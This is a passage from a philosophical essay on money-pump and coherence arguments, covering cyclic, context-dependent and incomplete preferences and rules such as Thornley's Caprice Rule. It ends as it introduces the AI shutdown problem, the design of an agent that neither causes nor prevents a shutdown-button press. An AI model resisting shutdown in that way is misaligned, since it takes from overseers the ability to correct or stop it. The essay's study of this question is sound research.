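But Schwartz's rule also lets her waste money. If we add "A with $25 less" to the list, it must be in the group, because she prefers it to B. So if the agency made the $25 fee for A optional, the rule would let her pay it. Thoma argues that no rule based only on preferences between outcomes could allow B but forbid A with $25 less. She thinks such a rule would have to treat the two alike, because the tenant prefers each of them to exactly one of the other three options.

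Gustafsson uses a rule that does separate them, so this isn't quite right. The rule forbids an option if the agent prefers some other option both to it and to everything it is better than. The tenant prefers A both to A with $25 less and to B, which is the only thing she likes less than A with $25 less. The rule therefore forbids paying the fee. It doesn't forbid B, because she prefers B to C but doesn't prefer either version of A to C.

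However, this works only while A is available for free. By the third offer in the standard pump, the tenant has to choose between B and having A with $25 less, and the same rule now requires her to pay. Thoma's more general point therefore still holds for a series of choices. Preferences between the remaining outcomes don't show what was wasteful about the series.

Thoma thinks we can explain the waste by what the tenant wants, which is space, a good view, a short commute and money. Her preferences between flats come from weighing these against each other. If she pays $25 to end up where she started, she has less money and no more of anything else she wants. The same criticism doesn't apply if she ends up in B or C without paying, because each is better than A in at least one respect.

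This is also how the argument about resources identifies waste. The argument gives the tenant a reason not to go round the circle and pay, but it doesn't by itself give her a reason to stop having cyclic preferences. Thoma points out that the tenant could act against one of her preferences at the crucial moment, or change it temporarily, and otherwise stay as she is. Thoma thinks the case for giving up the cycle applies only to agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across situations.

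### Would the agent repair itself?

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to remove all its irrationalities if doing so was "not too expensive in terms of resources". The traveller could remove its circular preferences by redesigning itself, or by building a successor that prefers Palo Alto to Berkeley, and either of them to San Francisco.

Bales points out that the original agent may not want such a successor. If the successor is in San Francisco, it will pay for a taxi to Palo Alto. The original would rather be in San Francisco, so by the original's standards, the successor has paid $30 to make things worse. This assumes that the original cares where its successor ends up, not just where it goes itself.

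If both agents start in Palo Alto, the original takes 30 taxis in a month and ends up back there, while the successor never leaves. The successor therefore finishes in the same city with $900 more. The original can see that the successor's outcome is better without deciding how much any city is worth.

If both agents start in San Francisco, the original spends $900 and ends up back in San Francisco. The successor pays $30 to go to Palo Alto and stays there, so it finishes with $870 more. The original prefers San Francisco, so the loss Bales describes is real. But if the original would pay at most $50 to be in San Francisco rather than Palo Alto, it should still prefer the successor's result, because the $870 saving is much larger than the loss.

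An agent that rarely has the chance to go in circles has little to gain from changing its preferences. If the tenant will only ever choose once, between A and C, reversing her preference for C would prevent no losses and would lead her to choose the flat she now considers worse. An agent that already avoids loss-making trades by sticking to plans also has little to gain. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig argue in *How Bad Is Incoherence?* that there is little evidence that incoherence does people much harm, or that they fail to learn to avoid the harm when it does.

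Even when repair is worthwhile, the traveller has to decide which preference to reverse. Depending on its choice, its successor would settle in Palo Alto, San Francisco or Berkeley. The traveller prefers the San Francisco successor to the Palo Alto one, the Berkeley successor to the San Francisco one, and the Palo Alto successor to the Berkeley one, so its preferences between repairs run in the same circle as its preferences between cities. Any of the three repairs would be better than spending $900 on taxis, so it could pick one at random. But if it kept changing its mind, it could waste its money on repairs instead.

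The agent might do better to keep its preferences and adopt a rule against returning to any city it has left that month. It would then take at most two taxis, and could still choose San Francisco over Palo Alto whenever those were the only two options.

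## What if the agent's preferences depend on context or history?

An agent whose preferences contain no cycles at any one time can still lose money if those preferences change from day to day. Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts mentions a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Suppose instead that an agent values the ball at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. A trader sells it the ball for $14 on Tuesday and buys it back for $11 on Wednesday. The agent likes both deals, because it pays $1 less than its Tuesday valuation and gets $1 more than its Wednesday valuation. But it ends up with no ball and $3 less than it started with. If the trader comes back every week, the agent loses $156 a year.

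Whether this is exploitation depends on why the agent's price changes. Suppose it holds a party every Tuesday and likes to decorate with a red ball. Having the ball for the party is worth $5 to it, the difference between its two prices. It paid $3 in rent, so it came out $2 ahead. If instead it has no special use for a ball on Tuesdays, and something about the day sways it into offering more, it got nothing it wanted for its $3.

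The two trades are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from a record of them which kind of agent made them, though we might be able to tell from other choices. On Monday, the agent that gives parties would pay up to $5 to have a ball delivered the next day and collected the day after, while the agent merely swayed by the day would pay nothing for this. If the second agent could foresee the two trades, it would pay up to $3 to keep the trader away.

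Grace says that a creature that really values the balls differently on Tuesdays isn't incoherent, so it has no internal reason to change. But its owner might disagree. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have had the same ball for $2 less. This is a waste only if we consider the system and its owner together.

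### When the menu changes the choice

Preferences can also depend on what else is on offer. In an example adapted from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa (1957), a diner orders chicken when the menu lists only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also lists frog's legs. This breaks a standard consistency condition, which requires that if you choose a dish from a long menu, you still choose it when a dish you didn't choose is removed. But the diner's choices make sense, because he doesn't know the restaurant and a kitchen that can cook frog's legs can probably cook steak well.

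The economist Amartya Sen gives two more examples of this kind in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). A dinner guest who would like an apple won't take the last one in the basket, but would take one if there were two. Someone else would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance also offered cocaine. Sen concludes that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

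Someone who controls the menu might make money from such people. Suppose the diner will pay $2 to change his order from chicken to steak when frog's legs are on the menu, and $2 to change it back when they aren't. A waiter could add frog's legs to the menu, collect $2, cross them off and collect another $2. In general, if an agent will pay up to *a* to switch from one option to another when a third is on the menu, and up to *b* to switch back when it isn't, whoever controls the menu can take almost *a* + *b* each time they add and remove the third option.

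This doesn't work on a diner who treats the menu as evidence of what the kitchen can cook, though. If the waiter tells him that the frog's legs have sold out, he still knows that the kitchen can cook them, so he keeps his steak. The waiter could get the $4 by lying about what the kitchen can cook and then admitting it, but that would exploit the diner's false belief, not the structure of his preferences. It would also be hard to repeat, because the diner would be unlikely to believe the next menu.

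The dinner guest isn't easy to exploit either. Suppose she pays 50 cents for one of two apples, and her host then removes the other. If she only minds taking the last apple, she hasn't done that and has no reason to give hers back. If she minds being the only person with an apple, she might pay another 50 cents to return it. She would then have lost a dollar, but only because her host embarrassed her and then charged her to end the embarrassment. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to break his windows is in a similar position, and we wouldn't call his preferences inconsistent.

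The case is different for a cinema-goer who buys a small popcorn when the choice is small or large, but a large when there is also a medium at nearly the same price as the large. She can see how big the large is, so she learns nothing about it from the medium, and she doesn't care which sizes she turns down. If she will pay to change her order each time the medium appears or disappears, the cinema can keep taking her money until she notices. With foresight, she could refuse to pay to switch to the large when she knew the medium was about to go.

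All three people break the same consistency condition, but only the cinema-goer has preferences that a dealer can repeatedly exploit without lying or making her situation worse. We could identify her only by knowing what each person wanted and what each could learn from the menu.

### Animals that look inconsistent

Biologists often assume that natural selection has produced animals that choose as if maximising something, such as their rate of energy gain. Choices among foods that run in a circle seem to contradict this assumption, but Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and their colleagues have built models in which an animal that does as well as possible in the long run makes such choices. One reason is that the food available now can indicate what will be available later.

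A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. An animal has three minutes to feed, and sometimes comes across two of these foods at once:

| Food | Minutes to eat | Units of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Berry | 1 | 3 |
| Nut | 2 | 5 |
| Clam | 3 | 7 |

It can eat only one of the two, and it spends any leftover time gathering other food, at 3 units a minute in good times and 1 in lean times. A berry and a clam appear together only in lean times, and the other two pairs appear only in good times.

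If the animal finds a berry and a nut, it should eat the berry. This gives it 3 units of energy and leaves two minutes to gather 6 more, for a total of 9, while the nut would lead to a total of 5 + 3 = 8. If it finds a nut and a clam, it should eat the nut, because 8 is more than 7. But finding a clam and a berry means that times are lean. The berry would then lead to a total of only 3 + 2 = 5, so the animal should eat the clam and get 7. Its choices form a cycle (berry over nut, nut over clam, clam over berry), even though no other way of choosing would give it more energy.

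If an experimenter offered the animal a berry and a clam in good times, it would eat the clam and get 7 units, when it could have had 9. It would make this apparent mistake because its rule works only where the pairs of foods carry their usual information, and the experimenter's pair doesn't.

Something like this may explain a result with real birds. Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, let starlings choose between options that delivered food with different probabilities after a delay. With some options, the birds learned soon after choosing whether food was coming. They couldn't use this information to change the outcome, but they strongly preferred options that gave it, even when those options were less likely to deliver food. This preference disappeared when the information came only just before the outcome.

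Vasconcelos and colleagues calculate that the birds' preferences would maximise their gains if they could act on the information, as a predator can when it gives up a chase it is sure to lose. Suppose a successful chase takes 10 seconds. With one kind of prey, the predator succeeds half the time but has to run the full 10 seconds to find out, so it catches something every 20 seconds on average. With another kind, it succeeds only one time in five but can tell after one second when a chase is hopeless. An average chase lasts 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 seconds, so the predator catches something every 14 seconds. If it had to finish every chase, each catch would take 50 seconds on average. The starlings in the experiment had to wait out the delay, so they lost food by choosing as if they could leave.

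An animal's history can also affect its choices by changing its state. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an option's value depends on the chooser's state as well as on the option. Animals have to learn about their options by trying them, so birds trained with different options may differ in hunger when tested. An experimenter who ignores this may mistake the effect of hunger for inconsistent preferences.

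These explanations all describe the animal's choices in more detail so that it still counts as maximising something. They are convincing because biologists have independent reasons to think that food and hunger matter to animals, and can test the explanations, for example by changing when the information arrives. Without some check like this, we could use the same method to describe any behaviour as maximising.

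### Everything maximises something

Grace gives the example of an airline that sells you a flight to Paris and then a flight home. You are back where you started with less money, but the airline hasn't money-pumped you, because you wanted to spend time in Paris. Similarly, someone might pay for a good dinner and then happily pay to be hungry again so that they could enjoy another. They value the change from hungry to full.

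Bales shows that if preferences can depend on time, even an apparent money pump can leave the agent better off. Suppose an agent starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. We can say that the agent prefers a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. If each swap is worth two pence to the agent, it has paid three pence and gained six pence worth of what it wants.

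We can do something similar with the agent's beliefs. Suppose it wants only money, but is convinced before each swap that the next piece of fruit has a coin hidden in it. Then each trade maximises its expected winnings. Bales notes that limiting the utility function isn't enough if we can still give the agent any probabilities we like.

Shah has a construction that works for every possible behaviour. A policy specifies what an agent does after each possible history, where a history is everything that has happened so far. For any policy, define a utility function U by

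U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy for ten steps gets a total of 10. An agent that departs from it at any of those steps gets at most 9. So the policy maximises U, whatever the policy is. This is true of a robot that only twitches on the floor, a robot that always picks the option labelled "A", and the traveller that spent $900 on taxis to end up where it started.

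Shah doesn't deny that people are likely to build AI systems that pursue goals. But he argues that this is a prediction about the people who build them, and that it doesn't follow from the fact that a system maximises some utility function.

The round-trip theorem has the same weakness. In the Tuesday example, the agent makes a round trip if the options are "ball" and "no ball". But if we count a ball on Tuesday and a ball on Wednesday as different options, the agent never makes a round trip, because on Wednesday it can no longer trade for a ball on Tuesday. The theorem is still true, but every set of prices now passes its test.

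### Which descriptions should count?

Several people have suggested ways to rule out the more far-fetched descriptions. We can test them on the two Tuesday agents. We want a rule that lets us fault the agent that is merely swayed by the day, but not the one that gives parties.

Wentworth proposes measuring preferences by the resources an agent spends, and specifying in advance what the preferences are about. This blocks Shah's construction, in which we decide what the agent cares about only after seeing what it does. But it doesn't distinguish between the Tuesday agents. Both wasted $3 if we say their preferences are about balls and money, but neither did if we say their preferences are about balls on particular days. We can measure how much money each agent spent, but we still have to decide which things it could have been spending the money on.

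*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* makes this decision by assigning value only to the final state. If that is the state on Sunday, both agents reach it with no ball and $3 less, so under the theorem the party would be a waste of money. One commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* complained that defenders of these arguments move between two claims. The modest claim is that an agent can be represented as maximising utility. The stronger claim is that it looks like a maximiser relative to some limited set of resources, which the commenter called "murky and un-argued for".

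Shah and Wentworth are closer on this than they first appear. Wentworth expects coherence theorems to be informative about a bacterium that has to use its energy efficiently as it swims in search of food. Shah agrees that the theorems are informative if we assume that a system has no preferences about how it uses its resources and wants other things that those resources can affect. He thinks these assumptions are easy to make for many real systems. He objects when people make abstract arguments about intelligent machines that rely on these assumptions without stating them.

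The assumptions can fail even in a market. Suppose some schoolchildren are playing a stock-market game with pretend money, and all they want is to make the share prices show funny numbers. They will ignore easy profits and look like bad traders if we judge them by their winnings. But they need pretend money to move prices, so a child who wastes it on the first day will have less to use on the second. Until the last day, the children therefore have a reason not to waste money, even though none of them is trying to get rich.

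Another suggestion is to admit only simple utility functions. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes treating a system as a maximiser only when this is the most efficient way to predict it. To predict a chess program, it is easier to ask what you would do if you wanted to win than to work through its code by hand. To predict the twitching robot, you could write a short program that prints "twitch" repeatedly. A program that modelled the whole world and worked out which twitch would maximise the robot's utility would be much longer and no more accurate.

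Shah replied that this proposal proves too much. Many people who don't understand computers find it easiest to predict a laptop by imagining that it wants something, but this doesn't mean they should worry about it taking over the world. Another reader pointed out that we may have to work out how a system behaves before we can find the most efficient model of it, and by then we no longer need the model to judge whether the system is dangerous. Shah does accept a connection between simplicity and goals. If a system contained an explicit utility function and maximised it, he would expect the function to be fairly simple and the system to pursue goals most of the time.

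Simplicity rules out the twitching robot's utility function, but it doesn't help with the Tuesday agents. We can say in a few words that a ball is worth $5 more on Tuesdays, and this predicts both agents' trades equally well. We can also describe the agent that paid three pence to get its apple back simply, as an agent that likes to keep moving on to the next fruit. But a person with many subtle tastes might need a very long description, and we wouldn't want to conclude that they lacked those tastes.

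The philosopher John Broome proposed a stricter rule, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering.

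Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. He ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome first, going to Rome second, mountaineering third, and staying at home instead of going mountaineering last. This ranking is consistent, but it requires him to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Nobody could offer him a choice between them, because which one he gets depends on what else was on offer, so we can't check this preference by watching what he does. On Broome's rule, the defence works only if it is rational to care about having been a coward.

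This rule does distinguish between the Tuesday agents, because a party is a good reason to want a ball more on one day than another, but the mere fact that it is Tuesday isn't. Under the same rule, the visitor to Paris is not at fault, but the agent with the fruit is, unless that agent has some reason to want a carrot at time 2 in particular.

The rule requires us to judge which preferences are rational. Broome accepts this because he thinks consistency would otherwise require nothing of anyone. But arguments about waste were appealing partly because they required no such judgement. The rule is also less useful for predicting what an agent will do, because someone could build a machine that cares about Tuesdays for their own sake, even if that preference is irrational.

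### Looking inside the agent

Grace has a different answer to Shah. She argues that an agent isn't coherent just because an observer can describe its behaviour as coherent, since coherence also depends on the preferences and beliefs the agent actually has. She imagines a creature called Alex that twitches on the ground. Alex's twitching maximises some utility function, but Alex may want something else and be failing to get it. If Alex can notice this and has the means to change, it will probably stop twitching.

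Her more realistic example is a program that arranges a gym membership for you. It offers to pay $5 a week for an ordinary membership, then agrees to pay $7 for one that adds morning classes. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You end up paying $6 a week for a membership whose morning classes you can't use, when you could have had the ordinary one for $5. Perhaps the program just likes agreeing to things. But if it wants you to have a good membership and to keep your money, and it weighs these aims differently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change how it makes decisions.

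It isn't obvious what it means for a preference to be inside an agent rather than a pattern in its behaviour. To show that the idea makes sense, Grace describes two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the rest. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars stay parked, but for different reasons, and we would expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

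If we could inspect the Tuesday agents, we might find that one contains a plan for a party that needs a red ball, and that the other contains a pricing rule that depends on the day. This would explain why they answer differently on Monday. Grace suggests that something inside an agent counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This test still relies on behaviour, but it includes what the agent would do in situations that haven't come up, so it gives us more information than a record of trades.

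However, an agent might contain nothing except pricing rules. Then it would have no aim for the ball to serve, so we couldn't say whether it had got what it wanted for its $3. Grace accepts that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences beyond a tendency to behave in certain ways.

An agent might also have real preferences that don't combine into one ranking. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* draws on a theory that values are context-dependent influences on decisions, which reinforcement strengthens or weakens. An agent that values dogs and diamonds might learn to make sensible plans that don't waste resources it could use to get more of either, but it wouldn't necessarily apply a single utility function in every context.

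Like the student who weighed job offers differently in two tasks, an agent of this kind could still lose money between contexts. It might buy a diamond for $15 in a jeweller's shop and sell the same diamond for $10 at the dog show. It could limit such losses by setting a budget before it enters the shop, while still caring more about diamonds there than at the dog show.

### Coarse outcomes or fine ones

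All these proposals are attempts to escape a dilemma about how to describe outcomes. If we describe them coarsely, for example by giving only the traveller's city and how much money it has at the end of the month, the argument about resources has force, because it implies that 30 taxi rides in a circle were a waste of $900. But the traveller might not care about outcomes described this way, because it might enjoy the rides.

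Or we can describe outcomes finely, including the date, the menu and everything that has happened so far. Then we leave out nothing the agent cares about. But no two outcomes will ever be the same, so the agent can never return to where it started, and the argument rules out nothing.

Some descriptions in between are useful. Suppose we distinguish a ball on Tuesday from a ball on Wednesday, but don't distinguish morning from afternoon. Then the agent can rent a ball every Tuesday without wasting anything. But if it buys a ball for $14 on Tuesday morning and sells it back for $11 that afternoon, it has lost $3 for nothing. The argument works at this level if the agent cares which day it has a ball but not what time of day. We have to learn that from outside the argument, as we'd expect from Sen's conclusion.

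The lost $3 is a cost to the agent because it wants money, even if only as a means. But we can't tell whether it got something it wanted in return without knowing its other goals.

Sometimes we know what an agent is meant to achieve. People who pay into a pension fund want money when they retire, and don't care which shares the fund holds on a given day. If the fund's trading program keeps buying shares at $14 and selling them at $11 a day later, with no reason to expect a profit, we can call this a waste. We know much less about what a system wants when its goals emerge from training. The claim that rewarding a system for results will make it care about results is a claim about training, and doesn't follow from a theorem about preferences.

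Bales raises the possibility that once we know enough about an agent's goals to make the theory informative, we may learn more from the goals than from the theory. In the pension fund case, we already know from the goal that the program should try to make money. The argument about resources adds that the prices it uses for different shares, and on different days, should be consistent unless it has a reason for the difference that relates to the money it will pay out.

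## What if the agent cannot rank some of its options?

An agent's preferences can be free of cycles and the same in every context, yet still leave some pairs of options unranked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom rules this out. Suppose a graduate is choosing between jobs as an accountant and a musician, and prefers neither. The accountancy firm then adds $100 a year to its offer. If she had found the jobs equally good, she would now prefer the accountancy job. If she still prefers neither, she had not ranked the two jobs, and her preferences are incomplete.

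The economist Robert Aumann saw nothing irrational in being unable to rank some options. According to Sami Petersen's abstract on PhilPeople, Aumann claimed that completeness, the requirement that an agent can rank all its options, is inaccurate as a description of people and has little appeal as a norm.

We can't detect incompleteness from a single choice, because the graduate has to take some job and might toss a coin, just as an indifferent person would. The small bonus is a better test, but it isn't conclusive, because someone who can rank everything might ignore a bonus too small to notice. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which tests like this reveal incompleteness.

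### Why a lack of preference isn't a tie

Thornley describes one way such preferences could arise, in a comment on Wentworth and Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Each career gets a score for love and a score for money. The person gives love a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, and money the rest, but has no exact weight within that range. They prefer one career to another only if it does at least as well at both ends of the range, and better at one.

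Suppose the musician's job scores 10 for love and 0 for money, and the accountant's job scores 0 for love and 10 for money. A raise takes the accountant's money score to 11, and a fee takes it down to 9.

| Job | Total if money has weight 0.6 | Total if love has weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 6 | 4 |
| Accountant with a raise | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Accountant minus a fee | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Musician | 4 | 6 |

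The graduate prefers accountancy with the raise to accountancy without it. But she can't rank any of the three accountancy offers against music, because each scores higher than music in one column and lower in the other. Only a large change would settle the choice. She would prefer accountancy if its money score rose above 15, and music if that score fell below about 6.7.

Her lack of preference is therefore not transitive. She has no preference between plain accountancy and music, and none between music and accountancy with the raise, but she prefers accountancy with the raise to plain accountancy. If we treated each lack of preference as a tie, we would have to give all three jobs the same utility, which would fail to represent the one preference she has.

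### The pump and a rule that blocks it

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for preferences like these in 1997. The graduate starts with a contract for the accountant's job, and an employment agency makes her two offers:

1. She can swap the accountant's contract for the musician's.
2. If she accepts, she can swap the musician's contract for the accountant's by paying a fee.

Neither swap goes against her preferences, so she might accept both. She would then have the contract she started with and less money.

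But her preferences don't require her to accept either offer. To address this, Gustafsson appeals in *Money-Pump Arguments* to principles of precaution, which roughly tell an agent to avoid a situation where it might choose something worse and can't get anything better. A critic can reply that the later choice is up to the agent, so it can enter the situation and choose well.

Thornley proposes a rule for doing so, which is never to choose an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this rule, the graduate can still accept the first swap, turning down the accountant's job. When the agency then offers her the accountant's job minus the fee, she refuses because this is worse than the job she turned down. She stays a musician and pays nothing. If she refuses the first swap, she stays an accountant and also pays nothing.

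This resembles resolute choice, but it avoids the usual objection that a resolute agent with circular preferences has to pass up something it prefers. The graduate doesn't prefer the accountant's job minus the fee to the musician's job, so she doesn't pass up anything she prefers. Thornley, who posts on LessWrong as EJT, describes the past plan as a tiebreaker.

The rule never forces her to act against a preference if her preferences are transitive, she has foresight, and she knows what is on offer. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. She prefers B to C, but the rule forbids B because it is worse than A. Since her preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A, so turning down A could only have led to something worse. She would have foreseen this and kept A.

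The order of the offers can also create a chance to gain. Suppose the agency will swap the accountant's contract for the musician's, and then the musician's for the accountant's with a raise. If the graduate accepts only swaps she strictly prefers, she refuses the first and never gets the raise. Thornley extends his rule to cover options she will be able to get later. She shouldn't follow a plan if another available plan does at least as well at every weighting of love and money, and better at one or more. He calls this the Caprice Rule, after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's. It requires her to make the first swap, after which she can stay a musician or return to accounting with the raise.

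### When does the rule prevent losses?

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) formally defines an agent as *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. An agent is *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to.

Petersen's rule builds on one from Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Bradley's rule, you first drop every option you like less than some other option. You then drop any remaining option that you find exactly as good as one you dropped. Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a tiebreaker. If several plans survive, you can't pick one that was worse than another plan you could have followed earlier. This excludes the graduate's plan to pay for her old contract.

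His results require the agent's preferences to contain no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons with a strict preference anywhere in it. The tenant's preferences fail this condition. The graduate's satisfy it, and so do those of any agent with transitive preferences. Given this condition, Petersen proves the following:

- If there are no chance events, even an agent that looks only at the current offer is unexploitable.
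- If there are no chance events and the agent plans ahead using his rule, it is also opportunistic.
- With chance events, an agent that makes a fresh plan at every step gets a similar guarantee if the probability of each event doesn't depend on what it plans to do afterwards.
- An agent that uses foresight, working backwards from its later choices, doesn't need that restriction.

The restriction would matter if, for example, somebody good at predicting the graduate decided what to offer her based on what she would do next.

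The guarantees for agents that plan ahead assume that the agents know which offers might come. Suppose the graduate turns down an accountancy job to join an orchestra, which then unexpectedly halves her pay. If her only alternative is to pay a fee for an accountancy job, both options may be worse than the job she turned down. In that case, she can't follow Thornley's simple rule and has to do the best she can. Petersen points out that an agent with complete preferences can also regret choices it made in ignorance.

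### A committee whose members hold vetoes

Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* modelled an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. In his example, the agent keeps whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom. It won't trade either for the other, so nobody can exploit it by offering these swaps. A market works in a similar way, because traders only make exchanges that both sides accept, and the final allocation depends on who owned what at the start.

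Nate Soares later convinced Wentworth that a committee like this wastes opportunities. *Why Not Subagents?* illustrates the point with its two authors, who must agree on a pizza. The utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. If they start with mushroom, a cook will offer anchovy, and John will veto it. If they start with anchovy, the cook will offer pepperoni, and David will veto it. They keep what they started with in both cases, so David's expected utility is 2 and John's is 1.5.

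They could instead promise in advance not to use these vetoes. They would then end up with anchovy half the time, as before, and with pepperoni the other half. David's expected utility would rise to 2.5 and John's to 2. The promise also makes the committee's preferences complete, because the committee now ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom.

A simple promise doesn't always help both of them. If they were twice as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David's expected utility would be 7/3 with or without the promise. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising. Suppose John always gives up his veto, but David gives up his only if a coin lands heads. The chance of anchovy stays at two thirds, and the one third chance of mushroom becomes a one third chance of pepperoni, so each gains 1/3 in expected utility.

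They argue that the trick works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. If no three options fit this pattern, we can treat every lack of preference as a tie and describe the committee's preferences with a utility function. They conclude that a committee with no further bargains to make will act like a maximiser. They present this as an intuitive argument that somebody else might make rigorous, and note that it assumes the members agree about which offers are likely.

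### Does the bargain settle it?

Thornley replies that the committee loses only because it vetoes every trade that a member dislikes. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule can accept an unranked option on the way to a better one, so it doesn't need a bargain between members if it knows which offers are coming. If it cannot foresee a later offer, it may miss a gain, but it won't know that it did, so the loss gives it no reason to change its preferences.

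Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which offers it will get. Suppose the graduate holds the accountant's contract and can swap it for the musician's. There is an even chance that the agency will then offer her accountancy with a raise. If she plans to take the raise whenever she can, swapping gives her an expected total of 5.3 when money has the larger weight and 5.2 when love does. Keeping the accountant's job gives her 6 and 4 respectively. She can't rank these prospects, so Thornley's rule allows her to keep the job.

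One commenter thought this was a mistake. If she swaps, she will get either accountancy with a raise, which is better than what she has, or music, which is no worse. The commenter suggested that she should prefer to swap, since the result might be better and can't be worse.

Thornley shows that this principle leads to a cycle. Suppose a small bonus or fee never settles her choice between the two jobs. The principle would require her to prefer:

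- music to a coin toss between music minus a fee and accountancy with a bonus;
- that coin toss to accountancy;
- accountancy to a coin toss between accountancy minus a fee and music with a bonus;
- that second coin toss to music.

In each comparison, the first prospect is better if the toss lands one way, and if it lands the other way, the two prospects give her jobs she can't rank. An agent that wants to avoid circular preferences therefore has a good reason to reject the principle.

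The pizza example is different, because both members can calculate in advance that the vetoes give them less. If the committee compares complete policies by each member's expected utility, the Caprice Rule already excludes the vetoes. If the committee can also randomise, and no other policy would be better for one member without being worse for the other, then its policy maximises some weighted average of their utilities. So for any one set of possible offers, its behaviour will look like a maximiser's.

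But if the committee meets the same offers tomorrow, it can choose a policy that fits different weights, and so act like a different maximiser. To get a single maximiser, we have to assume that the committee either plans for all its future offers together or keeps the same weights throughout.

The designer of a short-sighted agent might do the planning instead. Thornley accepts that the designer could reduce the agent's losses by completing its preferences, but this depends on which offers are likely. Suppose the agent will choose between accountancy and music. Either choosing music would lead to an offer of accountancy with a raise, or choosing accountancy would lead to an offer of music with a raise, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Whichever job the agent takes and keeps, there is a 50 per cent chance that choosing the other job first would have led to an offer of the job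 it has, with a raise. Giving the agent a fixed preference between the two jobs wouldn't change this.

Wentworth also suspected that the rule completes an agent's preferences over time. Once the graduate has turned down accountancy with a raise, she will refuse plain accountancy and stay a musician, as though she preferred music. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit if we can sort options into groups so that the agent can rank any two options from the same group but no two from different groups. However many unexpected offers arrive, the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The graduate could still choose either the best accountancy job or the best music job.

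In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this may only make the agent complete its preferences at the start instead of later, since it picks one of several acceptable plans and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences. Petersen replied that the choice doesn't reveal a preference, because the agent might choose differently if it faced the same options again. The two are partly asking different questions, because we can predict an agent's next move within a plan from the plan alone, but to predict what it will do in a new situation, we need to know that it could have chosen a different plan.

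### Two prices and a long memory

An agent with incomplete preferences can have a higher price for selling something than for buying it. Suppose someone would pay up to $40 for an old clock but wouldn't sell it for less than $90. She can't rank the clock against amounts between those prices. If she buys the clock and resells it, or sells it and buys it back, she gains at least $50.

But she can miss a gain. A collector offers her $70 for the clock, and a shop sells an identical one for $50. If she trades only when she prefers the alternative to what she has, she refuses the $70 and misses the chance to end up with an identical clock and an extra $20. People often hold on to what they have in this way. Gerasimou's (2012) *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* explains this habit with a model of incomplete preferences. The model also covers people who put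 off choosing, and people who, like the cinema-goer, switch to a large popcorn when a medium is added.

If she knows about both offers, the Caprice Rule doesn't let her keep the clock and ignore them. She can sell and buy again, or sell and keep the $70. If she keeps the $70, she forgoes a clock and $20, so in effect she gives up the clock for $50, which is between her two prices. If she knows only about the collector's offer, the rule lets her refuse it.

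Blocking the money pump also requires the agent to remember which options it has turned down. Suppose two musicians with the same tastes can each pay a fee to become an accountant. Last week, the first turned down the chance to become an accountant for free, while the second never had that chance. Thornley's rule forbids the first musician from switching but allows the second to switch, although they have the same jobs and the same offer.

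Here context affects their choices but not their preferences. Neither prefers accountancy minus the fee to music, so the first musician gives up nothing she prefers by refusing. A dealer also can't charge her each time he changes the context, as the cinema could. But she has to remember what she has turned down, because if she forgets, she may pay to get her old job back.

A dealer could still use the rule to steer her. If he wants her to remain a musician, he can offer her accountancy at a money score of 14, which she can't rank against music. If she declines, she has to refuse every plainer accountancy job offered later. The dealer has then influenced which of two unranked careers she follows, though she hasn't lost any money or ended up with a job she likes less.

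### Agents that don't resist being shut down

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to solve the shutdown problem in AI safety. The problem is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise does its job well.

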